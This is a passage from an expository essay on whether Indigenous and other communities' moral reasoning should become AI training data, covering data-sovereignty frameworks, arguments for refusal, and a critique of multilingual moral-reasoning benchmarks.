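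The last sub-principle, on future use, requires whoever keeps the case to record where it came from, why the elder told it, and any limits on secondary use, which is use for a purpose other than the one its givers agreed to. This can conflict with the common practice of protecting people by concealing their identities. The Washington researchers edited some posts to conceal who wrote them, and Chidi and colleagues advise recording no names. But if a developer removes everything that identifies the source, later users won't know whose permission they need. The company could name the community and state its conditions without naming the two men, although in a settlement of 50 everyone would know who they were.

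Carroll and colleagues say that data governance must address all four principles, so a company could not make up for missing consent by paying generously. None of the four forbids recording the story or using it in AI. One of the principles' original aims was to help Indigenous peoples use data more for their own purposes.

### First Nations, Māori and Sámi frameworks

The CARE principles draw on OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A First Nations committee began developing the OCAP principles in 1998 while planning a national health survey. Ownership means that a community collectively owns its information, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research, including planning. Access means that First Nations can get information about themselves wherever it is held, and can decide who else may see it.

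The committee added possession, meaning physical control of the data, slightly later. CARE has no separate principle for it. A company could arguably follow CARE while keeping the fishing story on its own servers, provided the community governed its use. OCAP gives the community a stronger reason to hold the recording itself, because the First Nations Information Governance Centre regards possession as the way people can assert and protect their ownership.

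The Centre stresses that the OCAP principles are specific to First Nations, not general to all Indigenous peoples, and that each community may interpret them differently. In 2011 it found that researchers and others were distorting the principles, so it applied for trademarks, and by 2015 it had registered the name.

Māori data sovereignty starts from the idea that data are a *taonga*, a treasured possession that people must actively protect. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, has published six principles (authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship) with 16 sub-principles. The Māori term for the relationships principle is *whakapapa*, or genealogy, and Brown and colleagues describe Māori research data as genealogically connected to people, places and histories. If the fishing story were Māori, a developer would therefore need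 to ask which family line it belonged to, and whether an *iwi* (a tribe), a *hapū* (a subgroup of an iwi) or another Māori collective held authority over it. Māori can also appeal to Te Tiriti o Waitangi, their 1840 treaty with the British Crown, when they deal with New Zealand's public universities, but the treaty is likely to carry less weight with an AI company in California.

The Sámi live under four governments, those of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. In 2024 the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in all four countries, adopted its own principles based on CARE. The Council's *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)* explains that the principles are meant to let the Sámi and their representative institutions control data that they have helped to produce. This is narrower than the Māori definition, which covers data about Māori whoever produced them. Read literally,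 the Sámi principles would cover a recording of a Sámi elder describing a quarrel but might leave out an old ethnographer's account of it.

### What the UN Declaration does and does not bind

Advocates of these frameworks rely heavily on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions. The article lists oral traditions among its examples, so it plausibly covers the elder's story.

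The article does not mention data or say that outsiders need consent. Advocates infer the consent requirement by reading it alongside other articles. Article 18 gives Indigenous peoples a right to participate in decisions that would affect their rights. Article 19 requires states to consult them in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. It is reasonable to apply these articles to a private company's dataset, but doing so extends them beyond their text.

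A declaration is also not a treaty, so states do not ratify it. Article 31 calls on states to take effective measures to protect the rights it describes, but the declaration creates no direct legal duties for companies, and a developer generally has none until a national law or a contract creates them. By contrast, Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization is a treaty that requires the states that have ratified it to consult Indigenous peoples.

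National law varies widely. The following examples come from an unofficial, machine-made UN transcript of a meeting in Geneva on 14 July 2026. Venezuela's delegate cited a constitutional article that protects the collective intellectual property of Indigenous knowledge and prohibits patents on it. Mexico recognised Indigenous peoples as legal persons in a 2024 constitutional reform, and its government was drafting a general law and planned to consult 16,728 communities on it. Australia endorsed the Declaration in 2009, but Anne Dennis, a councillor with the New South Wales Aboriginal Land Council, complained that the country had never incorporated the Declaration's standards into domestic law. Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaii at McGill University in Montreal, said that neither Canada nor the United States had a central system for regulating Indigenous data sovereignty.

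### What Indigenous representatives asked for in July 2026

The Geneva meeting was a panel on AI held by the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council. Many of the requests made there closely matched CARE's principle of authority. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, in *EMRIP19* (2026), objected that governments, academics and businesses were making datasets from Indigenous knowledge and languages and opening them to AI developers. It said that clicking a box was not free, prior and informed consent, because the knowledge was collective and decisions about it had to follow a people's customary law. It wanted companies to prevent commercial use without collective consent, and it asked for funding for technology that communities control directly.

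Maren Storslett, of the Sámi Parliament in Norway, asked for real influence over how data on Sámi languages, culture and knowledge are collected, governed and used. She thought Indigenous rights should apply throughout the life of an AI system. The organisation Action for Human Rights proposed a council, set up by law, that could veto public-sector AI projects. It also wanted compulsory impact assessments for any AI system that affects Indigenous lives or lands.

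A delegate from another organisation asked how anyone would respect sacred protocol when setting up or consulting a "virtual or artificial elder". The delegate also wanted safeguards against consent fabricated by AI. With enough recordings of the elder in the fishing case, a company could make a chatbot that imitated the elder's voice and judgements, and permission to record one story would not cover that.

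Some speakers had priorities other than keeping data out of AI. A delegate of the Veps, a people of north-western Russia, warned that many Indigenous peoples would have no access to AI unless somebody systematically built up data in their languages. The president of Hmong Heritage wanted help to correct what AI systems say about his people. Both made a version of the case for inclusion, although the Veps delegate wanted Indigenous peoples to lead the work. Many other speakers worried about the land, water and energy that data centres consume, which was the focus of Grist's report on the panel.

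A week earlier, the UN had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in Geneva. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Chadian environmental activist and former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, took part. In an interview with Obara (2026), she said that no AI system affecting Indigenous peoples, their data or their territories should go ahead without their consent. She also wanted companies to give communities ways to challenge or remove inaccurate or harmful representations. Someone from the fishing community could then object if an assistant used the story to claim that people there always put cousins before parents-in-law.

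At the panel, the European Union and several governments, including those of Australia, Canada, Mexico and Colombia, endorsed consent. These endorsements do not oblige any government to legislate. New Zealand's delegate spoke about growth in the Māori economy and did not mention data sovereignty.

### The debate on Canada's AI strategy

In summer 2026, Canada launched AI for All, a national strategy that prioritizes sovereignty, meaning Canadian control over computing power, cloud services, data and skills. OpenCanada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* responds that First Nations were asking who controls information long before the government took an interest, though it grants that the two kinds of sovereignty have different political and legal origins.

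The article distinguishes consent to collect information from consent to train AI on it. Suppose the elder had told the fishing story in 2010 for a project to revive the local language. Permission for that project would not let the archive pass the recording to an AI developer, even if everyone involved had signed a form. Many of the recordings most useful for a case repository were probably made before anyone thought to ask about AI.

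OpenCanada also distinguishes representation from authority. An AI system could become very good at producing material about Indigenous peoples even if they had little say over the information behind it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fill the gap only by collecting more cases. Better answers might help the woman with her late brother's loan, but her community could still have no control over the precedents the assistant used.

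Control would require different arrangements for different communities. One First Nation might want its own servers, while others might prefer a regional data centre or a commercial cloud service under a negotiated agreement. The choice of company matters as well as the location of the servers. A technology founder at the Geneva panel pointed out that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data.

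Canada's delegate in Geneva said that Indigenous data sovereignty must extend to "data, algorithms, and systems", which goes further than many governments have. But the delegate's specific promise to protect Indigenous cultural and linguistic expression applied to AI tools designed and built in Canada, so it would not cover ChatGPT. Arista, on the same panel, observed that governments promise AI for all while few people taking part in the discussions have training in both computer science and Indigenous knowledge.

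### Whether CARE is too general to decide cases

Two people could accept all of the CARE principles and still disagree about the fishing case, because the principles don't specify how large the community's share of the profits should be or whether a new version of the assistant requires new consent. Arista thinks the problem extends beyond CARE because, in her experience, even people on Indigenous projects have little agreement about what data sovereignty means, let alone how to put it into practice.

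Supporters reply that each people is supposed to fill in the details. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes CARE as a minimum standard and supports local frameworks, some of which are older than CARE. A community's protocol might require that stories about a family stay within the community until the people in them have died. That would settle, at least for now, whether the company could have the fishing story. A worldwide rule detailed enough to settle it would take the decision away from the community, which is what CARE is meant to prevent.

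This answers the charge of vagueness well, but it works best for peoples with the institutions to write and apply such protocols. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori organisation, has produced both a data governance model and an AI governance framework, and Grist reports that leaders from 85 tribal nations meet every quarter as part of its work. A settlement the size of Kabulwarnamyo could hardly do the same without help. A developer who wanted cases from 500 communities might also need 500 separate agreements. Supporters can fairly say that proper collection requires this, but cases from large, well-organised peoples would probably enter the repository first.

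Local protocols do not solve the problem of enforcement. In 2020 Carroll and colleagues said more research was needed on mechanisms for putting CARE into practice. Six years later, Brown and colleagues report that New Zealand's universities have no internal way to track the Māori research data they hold, so they don't know what data they have or how much. A community cannot govern a recording if neither it nor the university knows the recording exists. At the Geneva panel, a member of the Expert Mechanism was still asking how to turn general principles into concrete ways of holding people accountable.

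Some communities have made progress by themselves. The First Nations Information Governance Centre says that dozens of First Nations communities have applied OCAP, and that communities have passed privacy laws, set up research review committees and signed data-sharing agreements. These measures work best while outsiders still need something from the community. A review committee can refuse to let the company record the elder, but once the company has a copy, the community must rely on contracts, licences or the company's good faith.

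People whose status is in dispute are in a weaker position. At the Geneva panel, an African delegate asked the Expert Mechanism to press governments on the continent to recognise Indigenous peoples in law, and a representative of the Khmer Krom said that Vietnam classes them only as an ethnic minority. Speakers of small languages who do not consider themselves Indigenous cannot invoke the Declaration. Carroll and colleagues suggest that other minorities and distinctive communities could base their own standards on CARE, but a developer would have even less legal reason to follow those standards.

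## The view that some moral reasoning should not become data

The CARE principles allow a community to turn a collector down, but they mostly cover how to collect and share data properly. Other writers start from the refusal itself. They think a community may have good reasons to keep some of its moral reasoning out of any archive, however fair the conditions, and that outsiders should not respond to a refusal by offering better terms.

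Two arguments support the view that some moral reasoning should not become data. The first is that a people that governs itself may decide what outsiders get to know. The second is that some knowledge works only between particular people in a particular place, so a record of it would be of little use elsewhere. The arguments can apply separately, since a community might happily publish a story that means nothing to strangers, or withhold an account of a quarrel that any stranger would understand. Most writers who make these arguments discuss anthropology or language technology, so applying them to case repositories takes a further step.

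### Refusal at Kahnawake

Audra Simpson, a Mohawk anthropologist from Kahnawake, a reserve in southern Quebec, studied how people there decide who belongs, a question Canadian law had made painful. Simpson (2007) explains in *On Ethnographic Refusal* that the Indian Act of 1868 took legal status as an "Indian" away from a woman who married a white man, and from her children, while a white woman who married an Indian man gained it. Mohawks had traditionally traced descent through the mother's clan, so the law reversed their rule. In the mid-1980s Canada put the women back on the federal register but let each reserve decide on its own members. Kahnawake drew up a code that required 50% Indian ancestry. Nobody was completely happy with it, and the community later replaced it.

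One man told Simpson that he had lived in Kahnawake all his life but could not stand for its council because he was not on the membership list. He thought it unfair that somebody who had left for 25 years could come back and have opportunities that he lacked. His complaint has a situation, a judgement and a reason, so it would make a good moral case. But when Simpson pressed him for more, he kept saying that no one seemed to know, though she knew that everyone did. She took him to mean that they both understood his position and should leave it there, so she did. Her article prints part of the interview and leaves out the clans, the calculations of ancestry and her own position.

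She asked herself whether she could publish something and still go home, and who would benefit if she did. Her limits were stricter than those of the professional bodies that regulate anthropologists in Canada and the United States. She stopped where publication would harm the man, damage the community's standing, or do nothing to support its sovereignty or correct outsiders' crude picture of it. She describes the method as working out "what you need to know and what I refuse to write in".

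Simpson concludes from history that outsiders' descriptions have helped governments take land and decide who counts as Indigenous. Captain Cook reported that the people of Australia were uncivilised and had no system of land ownership. His account supported the legal doctrine that the land belonged to nobody, which Australia's High Court overturned only in 1992. In 1851 Lewis Henry Morgan published a famous study of the Iroquois confederacy, to which the Mohawks belong. He expected white society to absorb the Iroquois. Scholars who followed him wrote mostly about ceremony and tradition, and overlooked people who argued constantly about nationhood and rights. An account of a membership dispute could also be used against the community it describes. A government lawyer, for example, could use it to try to show that Kahnawake discriminates.

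Simpson grants that some liberal readers find limits of this kind dangerous because they think everyone should have access to knowledge. A more specific worry is that the silence may not have helped the man in the interview, who also said he would like to know more about the law that had affected his family, if only out of curiosity. Simpson understood him far better than a stranger could, but one can also read the interview this way.

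In later work she extends the criticism to consent. Simpson (2017), in *The ruse of consent and the anatomy of 'refusal'*, presents refusal as an alternative to the politics of recognition, in which a state acknowledges an Indigenous people on the state's terms. Allegra Lab's *Mohawk Interruptus*, a review of her book of that name, explains that recognition requires tribes to display a particular version of cultural difference. Simpson argues that consent can be a technique of recognition. On this reasoning, a company that asks for permission to collect "Mohawk moral cases" has already decided what it wants from Mohawks and in what form, and the community can only accept or refuse a request it did not frame.

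### Three claims about research

In *R-Words*, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang build on Simpson's article to argue more broadly that social scientists invite marginalised people to speak but only want to hear about their pain. Researchers document the damage in the hope that a court or a government will put it right. In Tuck's experience the remedy rarely arrives, and the community is left with a story in which it is broken. Letting people take part in the research does not necessarily help, because they may also choose stories of loss. Llewellyn and Hoebel went to the Cheyenne looking for cases of trouble, and a company that asked a community for its hardest moral cases would be doing something similar.

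Tuck and Yang also claim that universities do not deserve some knowledge. They argue that academics collect examples of injustice without committing themselves to justice, and build careers on what other people tell them. In their view, consent forms make this worse by letting one person sign away wisdom that belongs to many. They compare stories to DNA, which a person shares with relatives, ancestors and descendants. This part of their case depends on how universities have behaved. They write that the academy has "not yet" shown itself responsible enough to hear certain stories, so it still could. An AI company could also try to earn that trust, although few communities would have much reason to be the first to give it.

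Finally, they claim that research may not be what a situation needs. Sometimes a community already knows what the research would find, and sometimes the people it is meant to persuade have closed their minds. If fisheries officials have ignored everything a community has told them about sharing fish, a hundred recorded cases may not change their policy, and a lawyer or a public campaign might do more.

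They want people to pass stories on appropriately, especially among loved ones, but not to turn all of them into social science. They also think refusal can direct attention elsewhere. Their example is the artist Ken Gonzales-Day, who removed the victim and the rope from old photographs of lynchings so that the viewer looks at the crowd. A researcher who followed this example might leave a community's moral reasoning alone and study what AI systems tell people about the community.

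Tuck and Yang decline to offer a general framework for refusal because each refusal depends on its own history. They also warn against borrowing Indigenous ideas of sovereignty for other settings, so a European minority with a small language could not simply adopt Simpson's argument. In *Data Refusal from Below*, Zong and Matias (2024) do apply refusal to large data-driven systems in general. They observe that discussions of refusal often take the standpoint of designers and policymakers rather than that of the people whose data is collected.

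### The right to opacity

The Martinican poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant claims a right to "opacity" for everyone, Indigenous or not. *For Opacity*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Poetics of Relation*, starts from what he takes to be the Western idea of understanding, in which I can understand and accept you only by measuring you on a scale that lets me compare you with others. Glissant argues that this reduces you to whatever the scale measures. He considers respect for difference an improvement, because I no longer rank you below me. But I still relate you to my own norm, so he would like to get rid of the scale.

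The key dimensions in the Washington process are a scale of this kind. A company might add Kunwinjku cases to a repository and describe them using dimensions it had developed for American cases, such as harm, fairness and personal choice. Even if it gave the Kunwinjku judgements equal weight, it would record only the parts of them that fitted those dimensions.

Opacity leaves room for relationships, since Glissant writes that he can feel solidarity with another person, or build something with them, without needing to grasp them. A doctor who knows that a family wants the patient's uncle present can wait for him before discussing an operation, even if she has no idea why it has to be that uncle. Glissant's position is harder to reconcile with a case repository, which has to compare a new question with old cases to work.

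A universal right to opacity would also protect people who have no good claim to it. Arturo Desimone asks whether such a right, if it became law, would suit the bankers who hide money on Caribbean islands near Glissant's own. Tuck and Yang avoid this problem by distinguishing people from power, which they think deserves the closest scrutiny. That seems right, but it means that not everyone has the same claim to opacity, and somebody has to decide who counts as powerful. *The Politics of Édouard Glissant's Right to Opacity* (2019) interprets opacity as a political achievement rather than a protection that a population already has, so a community whose stories are already on the web would have to win it.

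### Guided tours at Kabulwarnamyo

The argument about meaning does not depend on whether AI companies are trustworthy. Much of the evidence comes from Bird's fieldwork around Kabulwarnamyo in Arnhem Land. Bird and Dean Yibarbuk, a senior elder there who speaks 16 languages, describe it together in *Centering the Speech Community* (2024).

Bird arrived in 2016 hoping to collect a million words of transcribed Kunwinjku speech, but hardly anyone was interested. People did not turn up, or came only to say that something else was happening. Over three years, he and his colleagues ran six two-week workshops on language and technology. People soon tired of transcribing but enjoyed discussing words and their cultural significance. Nobody ever expressed a need for machine translation. They wanted to pass on knowledge to children, young rangers and newcomers. The Kunwinjku word for language, *kunwok*,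 covers speech and stories as well as the knowledge and land that go with them, so a transcript would hold only part of what they were trying to teach.

A lot of this teaching was about how to behave. Yibarbuk wants newcomers to learn enough to move around and sit with people, which he compares to having a passport. A local elder adopted Bird as her son, which gave him a place in the kinship system. He then needed most of a year to learn what to call everyone. Yibarbuk says it is rude there to call out to him by his first name, "Dean," because it is too direct, like pointing at someone.

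People already gave visitors a tour of the settlement to keep them from straying onto a sacred site or meeting a buffalo. Bird asked to record these tours, and made eight recordings, about 100 minutes in total, on a fixed route that Yibarbuk approved. The route passed 18 locations, including a spring, a dreaming site, the helipad and the founder's grave. Bird asked the guides not to disclose secret knowledge and paid them the standard rate for cultural work.

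This time people were eager to take part. They liked that a westerner was showing respect for their knowledge and learning about the land, and many were glad not to have to write anything. They did not mind that Bird had already heard the tour from others, and some wanted to give their own version.

This evidence comes from one small settlement and a researcher with family ties there. Bird and Yibarbuk mention that local people often smile and nod at outsiders in authority to avoid embarrassment, so the guides' statements that they enjoyed the tours are weak evidence. Their attendance is better evidence, because people had been willing to stay away from Bird's earlier sessions.

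Bird says that the recordings cannot be fully understood on their own. He would point at a plant and ask what it was, and the guide would name it and explain its uses. A listener at the same spot can see the plant and needs no translation, but a listener in another country cannot tell which plant the name refers to. Even at Kabulwarnamyo, a newcomer has to ask local people about whatever the recording leaves unclear, which Bird regards as an advantage. He kept the recordings private and let people use them only in the community. He could see no other way to be sure how people would use them, and the guides could not give informed consent without knowing that.

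The tours dealt mainly with plants, buildings and local history. They were partly meant to teach people to behave well, but they didn't involve judging quarrels. They are therefore good evidence that some knowledge depends on place, but only indirect evidence about moral reasoning.

### How a place can correct someone

The anthropologist Keith Basso found a closer connection between place and morality among the Western Apache of Cibecue, on the Fort Apache Reservation in Arizona. People there told short historical tales that began and ended with the name of the place where the events happened. When someone had behaved badly, an older relative might tell one of these tales in their presence without mentioning the misbehavior.

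*Stalking with Stories* (Basso, 1984) describes a 17-year-old who came to a girls' puberty ceremony with her hair in pink plastic curlers, although custom required women to wear their hair loose as a sign of respect. About two weeks later, at a family gathering, her grandmother told a tale about an Apache policeman who had behaved too much like a white man. The tale had nothing to do with hair. The young woman soon got up and left without a word. When Basso asked whether she was ill, the grandmother replied that she had shot her granddaughter with an arrow. Some two years later, Basso was travelling with the young woman and pointed out the place where the tale was set, and she told him that the place stalked her every day.

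Nobody stated a rule. The young woman had to work out for herself that the tale was about her, and her grandmother never had to accuse her. Afterwards the place reminded her whenever she passed it. People who know the tales can also mention only the place, without the story. The Los Angeles Times' *Apache Custom of 'Speaking With Names' Gets Lifeline* reports that Apaches call this "speaking with names".

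A developer could easily turn this into a moral case in which a young woman wore curlers to a ceremony when she should have worn her hair loose to show respect. The case would be accurate and might help a guest decide what to wear, but it would turn the correction into a rule, which the grandmother had avoided doing. More careful methods, such as the adapted case brief, which analyses a story under legal headings, may preserve more of the tale, but the reader would still not be her granddaughter. A user who heard about the policeman from a chatbot would have little reason to suspect that the story was aimed at her.

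Basso published the episode, however, and readers who have never been to Arizona can follow it. Outsiders can learn a good deal about how such tales work without being able to use them. The argument about meaning is therefore stronger against an AI system that uses these tales to correct or advise people than against one that describes the custom.

### Tools for contact languages and for learning from people

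Bird instead proposes developing different technology for different languages. He would build speech recognition and machine translation for contact languages, such as Aboriginal English at Kabulwarnamyo. For oral languages, he would build tools that help people learn from each other.

Bird illustrates the difference with a conversation he had with an African scholar, who hoped that a translation app would let a Nigerian grandmother teach the family's traditional cooking to her granddaughter in Switzerland. Bird asked which of more than 20 dialects of Yoruba the app would use, what it would do with ingredients that have no English name, and whether developers would have to train it on private family conversations. The granddaughter already mixed some Yoruba into her English and wanted to learn more. Bird would prefer a tool that helped her do that.

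His own tools in Arnhem Land were very simple. When he met someone, he would take a selfie with them and record a short conversation about what they should call each other. When he got a phrase wrong at work, he recorded people's correction in a clip of 10 to 15 seconds, named the file with the English meaning and tested himself later. He imagines an app that could detect a learner's location and suggest words for that place. A similar tool might help a young person who has moved to the city decide which relative to ring about a debt.

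One reason Bird (2020) gives in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* is that treating Indigenous knowledge as a commodity may disenfranchise local authorities on it. A case repository could do this by being convenient. If a boy can ask his phone whether he owes his uncle an apology, he has less reason to visit his grandmother, and she has fewer chances to teach him anything else. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what people would do.

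Bird does not reject all data collection, and in *Reflections on the Design of Indigenous PhD Projects* he recalls working on projects that gathered language data in Cameroon, Papua New Guinea and Brazil. Community leaders usually agree to such projects and local people are paid to do the work, and he accepts that self-determination includes the right to take part. But he warns researchers not to mistake teaching for consent. People who tell a visitor the names of plants want the visitor to learn them. An elder who explains a family quarrel to help a newcomer behave better has not agreed to put it in a dataset.

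With better technology for contact languages, people would probably also bring more moral questions to AI systems. A woman who speaks Aboriginal English might start asking a chatbot about her late brother's loan once it could understand her properly. Bird's division of labour does not determine what the chatbot should tell her.

### Whether refusal leaves outsiders with the last word

AI systems will answer questions about a community whether or not it has contributed anything. Someone who asks about the Iroquois can get an answer based on Morgan and his successors, and if no Mohawk writes anything, those accounts go unchallenged. A supporter of inclusion could fairly say that refusing to contribute protects the community's reasoning but leaves its reputation to others.

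Defenders of refusal can reply that they do speak publicly. Simpson published a study of Kahnawake that contradicts the older picture, while withholding what she thought outsiders should not have. Allegra Lab's reviewer did not think this made the book incomplete, and thought readers should learn from more Indigenous people. This reply is a good one for peoples who have scholars writing in English, but it is weaker for a settlement like Kabulwarnamyo, where few people are likely to publish a rebuttal.

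They can also point out that a few hundred contributed cases would not replace what Morgan and other outsiders have already written, and that the company could advertise those cases as proof that its system understood the community.

A more practical reply is that developers can train a system to decline certain questions or send the user to the community. One of the five types of response in the Washington process was a refusal that sends the user to a professional, which would need only a small change to become "ask your aunt." The community would have to say which questions the system should not answer, but it would not have to supply the answers. The Kunwinjku primer that Bird quotes already refers its readers to Kunwinjku people.

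Doing this well in a chatbot would be harder. The woman with the loan may not mention where she comes from, and the system should not infer it from her name or her English. She may also have fallen out with the relatives she is supposed to ask. If a popular chatbot referred every curious stranger to Kabulwarnamyo, it could overwhelm the 50 people there. It would be better to tell strangers that the system has no answer and recommend something the community has chosen to publish.

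Declining is also less useful when someone has to decide anyway. If a child-protection algorithm gave no score for Māori families, an official would still have to decide whether a child was safe. Defenders of refusal might welcome that, because the official could talk to the family, but an official who knew nothing about Māori families could do as much damage as the algorithm.

Moral reasoning that is left within its community may still be lost. In 1996, after 37 years of annual visits, Basso told the Los Angeles Times that he had not come across people "speaking with names" for about 15 years. His older Apache friends had worried that place names were being lost. Some people in Cibecue had told him that children no longer knew the stories, and that some got into trouble because of this.

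Basso responded by writing more down, and he dedicated Basso (1996), *Wisdom Sits in Places*, to the grandchildren of Cibecue. A defender of refusal can support a record made for grandchildren and still object to its use as training data. Bird similarly put his tours on phones for use only at Kabulwarnamyo. Even with the record, the grandchildren would still need someone to take them to the places and tell them the stories there.

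## Does the gap change how AI systems judge?

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reports a remark often heard during a project in Paraguay, that AI models "don't understand Paraguayan values because they don't speak Guarani", an Indigenous language that much of the country uses. The remark combines two complaints, that models handle Guarani badly and that they lack the judgements Guarani speakers would make. A model could have only one of these problems. It could speak good Guarani and still judge as an American would, or know a great deal about Paraguay from Spanish texts but handle Guarani badly. A collection of moral cases mainly addresses missing judgements, but most experiments measure both problems together.

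### How one score gap can have four causes

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions about borrowing and sharing. It gets nine right in English and six right in the language of the fishing community from the earlier example. One of the questions it now gets wrong is whether a man who borrowed his cousin's net should have let the cousin choose first from the catch. Any of the following could explain the error, and whichever one did, the score would be six out of ten if it also caused errors on two other questions.

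| Cause | What happens with the net | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Weak language ability | The model misreads "borrowed" as "bought" and answers no | More training in the language |
| Translated test item | The translator wrote "bought", and the model correctly answers no to that story | Questions written in the language |
| Answer key from another culture | The model answers yes, as the community would, but English speakers wrote the key and it says no | A key from the community |
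| Missing judgements | The model understands the story and answers no, but the community's key says yes | Possibly the community's cases |

The first three are confounds, meaning they could also explain a result that looks like missing judgements. If the answer key comes from outside the community, the model loses a mark whenever it agrees with the community instead of the key, so its score falls as its judgements get closer to the community's. Such a key can also hide a gap. If the model and the key both apply English speakers' standards in every language, the model's scores will match across languages and nobody will notice that anything is missing.

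### Translated questions with a single answer key

*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multilingual Moral Reasoning Benchmark, which has 2,170 scenarios in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. The scenarios are single sentences, paragraphs or longer dilemmas. The researchers took the material from existing English datasets, translated it by machine and had bilingual people check it. They also removed scenarios with conflicting or ambiguous moral content, which made the benchmark less likely to include hard cases on which communities might differ.

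They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral, all now several generations old. On single sentences, GPT-4 agreed with the key 96.5% of the time in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese. The smaller Llama 3 model agreed 88.3% of the time in English, 65.2% in Vietnamese and 63.0% in Indonesian. Both models were given the same translations and scored against the same key, so Llama's much wider gap must come from the model, and weak language ability is the most likely cause. GPT-4's gap of about ten points could have any of the four causes.

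The longest scenarios are even less informative about a model's own judgement, because each one gives the model an ethical principle to apply by choosing one of three answers. Mixtral scored 27.6% on these in Vietnamese, which is worse than guessing. It probably failed to read the questions or to answer them in the right form. Zhou and colleagues also report that most differences between languages were not statistically significant. They treat this as a sign of inconsistency, but ordinarily it would mean that the tests did not detect a difference between the languages.

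Their more surprising claim is about fine-tuning, or further training on a small, specialised dataset. They fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on correct answers in one language and tested it in the others, then repeated the experiment with corrupted answers. They conclude that fine-tuning on low-resource languages, by which they mean Vietnamese and Indonesian, had a stronger effect than fine-tuning on high-resource ones, whether the answers were correct or corrupted. The table, calculated from their published scores, shows the average change in percentage points across the four languages not used for fine-tuning.

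| Language of the fine-tuning data | Correct answers, sentences | Correct answers, paragraphs | Corrupted answers, sentences | Corrupted answers, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +3.5 | +6.4 | −3.9 | −4.3 |
| Chinese | +2.7 | +11.5 | −4.1 | −5.2 |
| Russian | +8.9 | +6.6 | −6.0 | −8.2 |
| Vietnamese | +6.3 | +12.3 | −2.0 | −7.4 |
| Indonesian | +6.8 | +14.9 | −3.5 | −7.9 |

The claim about correct answers holds for paragraphs but not for sentences, where Russian helped most. Much of the benefit from Vietnamese also went to Indonesian, and vice versa, and these two languages had the lowest scores and therefore the most room to improve. The results don't support the claim about corrupted answers. Zhou and colleagues write that corrupted Vietnamese did the most damage and English very little, but Vietnamese did the least damage on sentences, and Russian did the most on both sentences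 and paragraphs. The paragraph scores after fine-tuning on English and on Russian are almost identical in all five languages, which looks like a copying error.

The Vietnamese data in this experiment was English material in translation, with the English answers, and contained no Vietnamese judgements. The experiment therefore shows at most that practice in Vietnamese helps a model reproduce English speakers' answers in several languages. It does not show that a few cases from a small language can improve a model everywhere.

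### Checking answers against each language's own speakers

A better test would compare a model's answers in Hindi with what Hindi speakers think. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attempts this as part of a larger study that tests 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The study uses two datasets with English answer keys, one with a Chinese key, and UniMoral, which has separate answers from speakers of each of the six languages.

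Their measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds, and runs from 0 to 1. The models scored highest in English on both English datasets. On the Chinese dataset they scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind, so a Chinese answer key gave Chinese no advantage. On UniMoral they scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models predicted English speakers' choices far better than Hindi speakers', even when Hindi speakers supplied the answer key.

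This is the study's best evidence that models judge less well for some language communities than for others. Farid and colleagues go further and say that UniMoral rules out translation as an explanation, because its scenarios and answers are both native to each language. But Kumar and Jurgens, who built UniMoral and also worked on *One Model, Many Morals*, describe it differently in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025). They started with 16 dilemmas from psychology, had a Llama model write 144 new ones in English, and added 200 from English-language Reddit forums such as r/AmItheAsshole. They then translated everything by machine and checked the results by hand, so only the answers are native to each language.

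An Arabic speaker was judging an American-style quarrel in translated Arabic, so the remaining gap could still come from the translation. The "native" answer key also relies on only three crowd workers per scenario, recruited through the platform Prolific, and uses the majority's answer.

Another possible explanation for the Hindi score is that the models picked the same option every time, regardless of the case. Kumar and Jurgens found that people chose the two actions about equally often. With that split, a model that always picked the same option would have an F1 of about 0.33, and the average score in Hindi was 0.32. This doesn't prove that the models were doing that, but it makes the score hard to treat as evidence of a distinct moral outlook.

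### Different judgements, similar reasons

Farid and colleagues also asked whether a model's reasons change with the language. They had a larger Llama model label the explanations that Qwen-3.5-27B, their best model, gave for its answers by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges an action by its consequences for everyone's wellbeing, was the most common kind in five of the six languages. In Hindi, deontology, which judges by duties and rules, was the most common. The reasoning followed similar steps in all six languages, with the model usually identifying the problem and applying a theory to it.

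If this is right, a model that switches to Arabic changes some of its verdicts without adopting a way of reasoning that Arabic speakers would recognise. UniMoral contains other evidence for this. Participants' moral values, measured by a questionnaire, did little to predict what the models chose. Concern about harm, which psychologists often regard as nearly universal, did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

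However, some of the similarity may come from the instructions. Five of the eight sets of questions belong to one English benchmark, and their prompts specify which approach the model should use. One prompt includes an instruction to answer as an expert in utilitarian ethics. Giving the same instruction in six languages is bound to make the explanations more alike. One expert checked the labels on 40 explanations, half in English and half in Hindi, and agreed with them fairly well, but nobody checked the labels in the other four languages. A model's explanation also may not describe what produced its answer.

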